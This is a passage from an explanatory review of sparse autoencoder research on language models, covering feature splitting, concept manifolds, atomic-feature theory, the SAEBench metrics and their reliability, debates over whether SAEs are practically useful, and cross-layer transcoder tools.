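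Some of what SAEs find may come from the training objective. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, showed mathematically that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a feature that is active only when another feature is active. For example, a "labrador" feature that fires only alongside "dog" is unstable, so training splits "dog" into separate breeds or removes labradors from it. With enough latents, the objective favours one latent for each direction in the data, by the same arithmetic that favoured "blue square". Splitting is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents hierarchies. Dorrell studied an idealised dictionary, but found no pair of latents that broke the rule among 3,700 in a real GPT-2 SAE.

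Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, questioned whether single directions are the right units. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days of the week lie around a loop, and those for colours and temperatures also form curved shapes, which they called manifolds. When they moved an activation along such a curve, the model's answers changed smoothly. The SAEs spread the loop over many latents that each covered a patch, and some patches overlapped. A few latents shared by all seven days could have described the loop, since it lies in a space of few dimensions.

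This would explain both splitting and the poor agreement between training runs, because there are many equally good ways to cover a curve with patches. A reply under the stitching post had already described one weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE splitting into separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-latent SAE. Bhalla and colleagues suggested treating the whole shape as the unit. They admitted that the word "manifold" was "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

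Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defended the original hope that SAEs can find basic units. They assumed that each representation is a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a fixed list, and proved two main results. First, if the inputs are varied enough, no dictionary can describe all the representations exactly with a lower maximum number of active entries per input than the atoms need, and any dictionary with fewer entries than there are atoms needs at least twice that maximum. Second, larger SAEs recover a larger share of the atoms, starting with the most common, if the number of active latents is set appropriately.

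They tested the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for tasks such as search. About 70% of the latents in a 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every larger one. Some general latents that had split into specific ones reappeared in larger SAEs. For example, the smallest SAE had one latent for words starting with "a", a medium one had separate latents for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", and the largest had both kinds. Peng and colleagues described the medium-sized SAE's latents as "molecules" that combine several atoms. On this view, the Einstein latent could be a molecule, and a larger dictionary with more active latents might separate its parts.

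Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem need not conflict with Dorrell's result that splitting continues indefinitely, because the two apply under different conditions. The theorem concerns dictionaries with fewer latents than there are atoms, and it caps the number of active latents without penalizing activity below the cap. Dorrell studied a penalty on all activity and dictionaries of almost unlimited width. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues took apart were trained with a penalty of that kind, which may have caused some of the combinations they found.

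The theory can also explain the curved shapes. Peng and colleagues showed that a small group of latents can trace the curve for dates or colours simply because they tend to be active together, so a curve does not rule out underlying atoms. They have not yet tested their predictions on the residual stream of a model that generates text, where Leask and colleagues found evidence against canonical units.

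## Benchmarking sparse autoencoders and building open tools, 2024 to 2026

If there is no single correct dictionary, as Leask and colleagues argued, researchers need another way to choose between SAEs. Most had compared SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with the same average number of active latents. But training already optimises both accuracy and sparsity, and a good score doesn't necessarily make an SAE useful. For example, an SAE with unlimited latents could give each activation its own latent and rebuild it perfectly with only that latent active, without explaining anything.

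Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench* to measure more of what researchers want from an SAE. They released a beta version on 10 December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025, with a paper that appeared that year at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Tigges is one of five equal first authors, with Adam Karvonen, Can Rager, Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom. According to the paper's contribution statement, Karvonen and Rager led the project and trained the SAEs, and Tigges helped build and maintain the infrastructure and worked with Bloom and Karvonen on the core metrics, which cover reconstruction and sparsity.

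### What the eight metrics measure

| Group | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | A language model can describe a latent and use the description to predict which texts activate it |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | A classifier can detect a known concept, such as a profession, from one or a few latents |
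| Concept detection | Feature absorption | General latents fire wherever their concept is present |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Suppressing some latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and little else |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Changing some latents moves Paris to Japan in the model's answers but leaves its language as French |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing the latents for one concept stops a classifier for another concept from relying on it |
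| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and no other |

Feature absorption is a side effect of rewarding sparsity. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but because that is redundant, the SAE can use fewer latents by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off. The general latent then fires on words that start with S, except "short". Such a latent might fire on 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. A researcher who looked only at the words that activate it would not notice the ones it misses.

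To measure absorption, the team trained a probe for each letter on the model's own activations, which gave them a direction for "starts with S". They then picked the SAE's main latents for that letter. These are the latent that best predicts the letter, plus any others that clearly improve the prediction. For each word that the probe classified correctly, they checked whether the main latents accounted for all of the activation's length along the probe direction. If not, they calculated

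absorption = other latents' share / (other latents' share + main latents' share)

If the main latents contribute 1 along the direction and the "short" latent contributes 3, absorption is 0.75. The benchmark averages absorption over all the words and subtracts the result from 1, so higher scores are better. It tests only spelling, and absorption could be more or less common for other kinds of concepts.

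SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The team took short biographies of professors and nurses and kept only the male professors and female nurses. A classifier trained on these texts to tell the professions apart also learns to use gender. The team then trained a second probe to detect gender, used it to find the latents most related to gender, and set those latents to zero. If the SAE keeps gender and profession apart, the first classifier should now do better on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

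(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

where the best possible accuracy is that of a classifier trained on balanced data. With made-up accuracies of 60% before, 75% after and 90% at best, the score is 0.5. The main results come from removing 20 latents, which the team considered few enough for a person to inspect.

### Matryoshka SAEs and the main finding

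The team trained over 200 SAEs with seven designs and three dictionary sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. They used the residual stream of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, and trained every SAE on the same text in the same order. The main finding was that improving reconstruction and sparsity does not reliably improve the other metrics.

Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest example. Their name comes from Russian nesting dolls, because each dictionary contains smaller ones that must also work alone. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, the training loss adds up the errors for several values of m:

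loss = ‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₗ‖²

where L is the full dictionary size. The version in SAEBench uses BatchTopK, so its loss needs no sparsity penalty. The nesting discourages absorption. If "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is not, the smallest dictionary has to describe the word "short" without its specific latent, so the general latent has to fire.

With fewer than 100 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction. But with 40 to 200 active latents, the paper ranks them best on five of its eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They beat the other designs by 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR. Most designs got worse on these two metrics as their dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka SAEs improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption.

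The advantage often disappeared above 200 active latents, and it did not appear on SCR in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggested that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

The ranking on absorption also changed between the beta and the final version. In the beta, basic ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs, but after the team improved their training, they had the most. The team thought the earlier result was due to a large number of dead latents, which never fire. A defect in an SAE can therefore improve its score on one metric, which is a reason to look at several together.

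*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) adds to *SAEBench*'s evidence for the main finding. In that paper, SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions did so about as well as other SAEs, but they did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR.

### Testing the tests

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check these metrics against. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generated artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions. Some of these features are active only when a more general one is, and some tend to occur together. The researchers then trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data and checked how well each latent detected the feature it matched best.

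Matryoshka SAEs again did best despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, peaked at about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but were poor at finding the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, these SAEs got better at reconstruction and worse at detecting features. This supports the main finding of *SAEBench* in a setting where the true features are known.

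The gap between SAEs and classifiers is harder to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that the gap comes from how SAEs are designed and trained, because they built their data so that every feature is a direction. But an SAE with 4,096 latents cannot give each of the 16,384 features its own latent, so some mixing is likely. They defended using fewer latents than features by arguing that real models also have more features than any SAE has latents, but acknowledged that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real models.

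*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a worse result from another artificial dataset. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

Chanin (2026) then audited the metrics themselves in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He works at Decode Research, co-wrote *SAEBench* and helped implement its absorption metric. He left out absorption and unlearning, and added a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He first ran each metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column below shows how far apart two SAEs' single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

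| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is almost as large as the score itself. Chanin also followed four SAEs through training. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP fell during training for all four. SCR fell for two of them even with ten latents removed. On artificial data, an SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR with ten latents than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score lower. He recommended that researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

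The results for 500 latents matter less for *SAEBench*, since Karvonen and colleagues had already reported that their rankings broke down at that setting. On artificial data, the correlation between SCR with ten latents and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, depending on how Chanin generated the data. The declines during training are stronger evidence, because they come from a real language model. Karvonen and colleagues had also found earlier that SAEs trained on a model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the finished model. They cautioned against blaming the metric, because the two models' classifiers started from different accuracies.

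Two of the five metrics that favoured Matryoshka SAEs are therefore doubtful, including one of the two with the largest margins. Absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the artificial data still provide a reasonable amount of evidence for these SAEs. Small improvements are much harder to detect. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 measures distinguished them better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A researcher who runs the benchmark once on similar SAEs may pick a winner mostly by luck.

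### Whether SAEs are useful in practice

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that on several of their own tasks, even the best SAE does worse than a simpler method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested how well classifiers detect known concepts across 113 datasets. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that read the activations directly.

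Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a safety task, detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They hoped that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents would work better on new jailbreaks. But ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks absent from their training data. A classifier using a single latent could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

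The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority and suspected that the field had invested too much in it. They still expected SAEs to help with debugging, and had used them to find misleading formatting differences in their own data. They cited Matryoshka SAEs as a reason for optimism.

Sam Marks and Neel Nanda, who both co-wrote *SAEBench*, disagreed about what the result meant. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not make such classifiers generalise better, so the experiment did not test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. Nanda, who was also on the DeepMind team, replied that he would have been satisfied if the SAEs had performed slightly worse, but a large gap implied that they had not found the right concepts. He added that this was only one of many results that had changed his mind. Marks's argument is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a test of whether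 SAEs find true features, but the linear probe is still the better choice for a developer who wants to catch harmful requests today.

Marks also discussed the biographies task behind SCR. Deleting gendered words from the text works well there, which makes success with an SAE less impressive. He thought SAEs were most promising for removing a correlation when no labelled data isolates it. SCR does not test this, because it uses gender labels to choose the latents.

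Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offered a way to reconcile the good and bad results. In the failures, researchers already had a concept and wanted to detect it or steer a model with it. Simple methods have an advantage here, partly because an SAE's reconstruction loses information from the original activation. In the successes, researchers did not know which concepts they were looking for and used an SAE to suggest candidates, such as concepts that might predict whether people click on a headline.

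This distinction fits most of the evidence, and Nanda likewise thought that most of the promising uses were in discovery. But SAEs are not necessarily the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simple methods could find spurious correlations, which is also a kind of discovery, as well as SAEs could. The distinction also exposes a gap in *SAEBench*, where six of the eight metrics start from something the researcher has already chosen, such as a letter, a profession or a body of knowledge to remove.

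### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes them. A transcoder addresses this by using sparse latents to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. Researchers use these latents to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model reached its answer to one prompt.

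Tigges wrote *Cross-Layer Coding* (2025), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), available as the package decode-clt. A CLT has one encoder per layer, and each layer has a separate decoder for itself and for every later layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so its CLT needs 12 encoders and 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 decoders. To save memory, the library can share one decoder across all the destinations of a source layer, which reduces the number of decoders from 78 to 12.

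In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report. Tigges co-wrote its section on transcoders with Stepan Shabalin, Mateusz Piotrowski, Jack Merullo and Gonçalo Paulo. They compared transcoder designs by replacement score, the share of influence in a graph that comes from the input words rather than from the transcoder's errors. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally beat single-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically.

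They also fine-tuned a set of single-layer transcoders for GPT-2 end to end, so that the model's predictions would change less when the transcoders replaced its MLPs. The difference in predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. They thought a different balance between the training goals might work better.

In a separate section, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen warned that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show many separate latents for particular combinations of numbers, like entries in a lookup table. A transcoder can therefore give the right output for each prompt and still misrepresent how the model adds in general.
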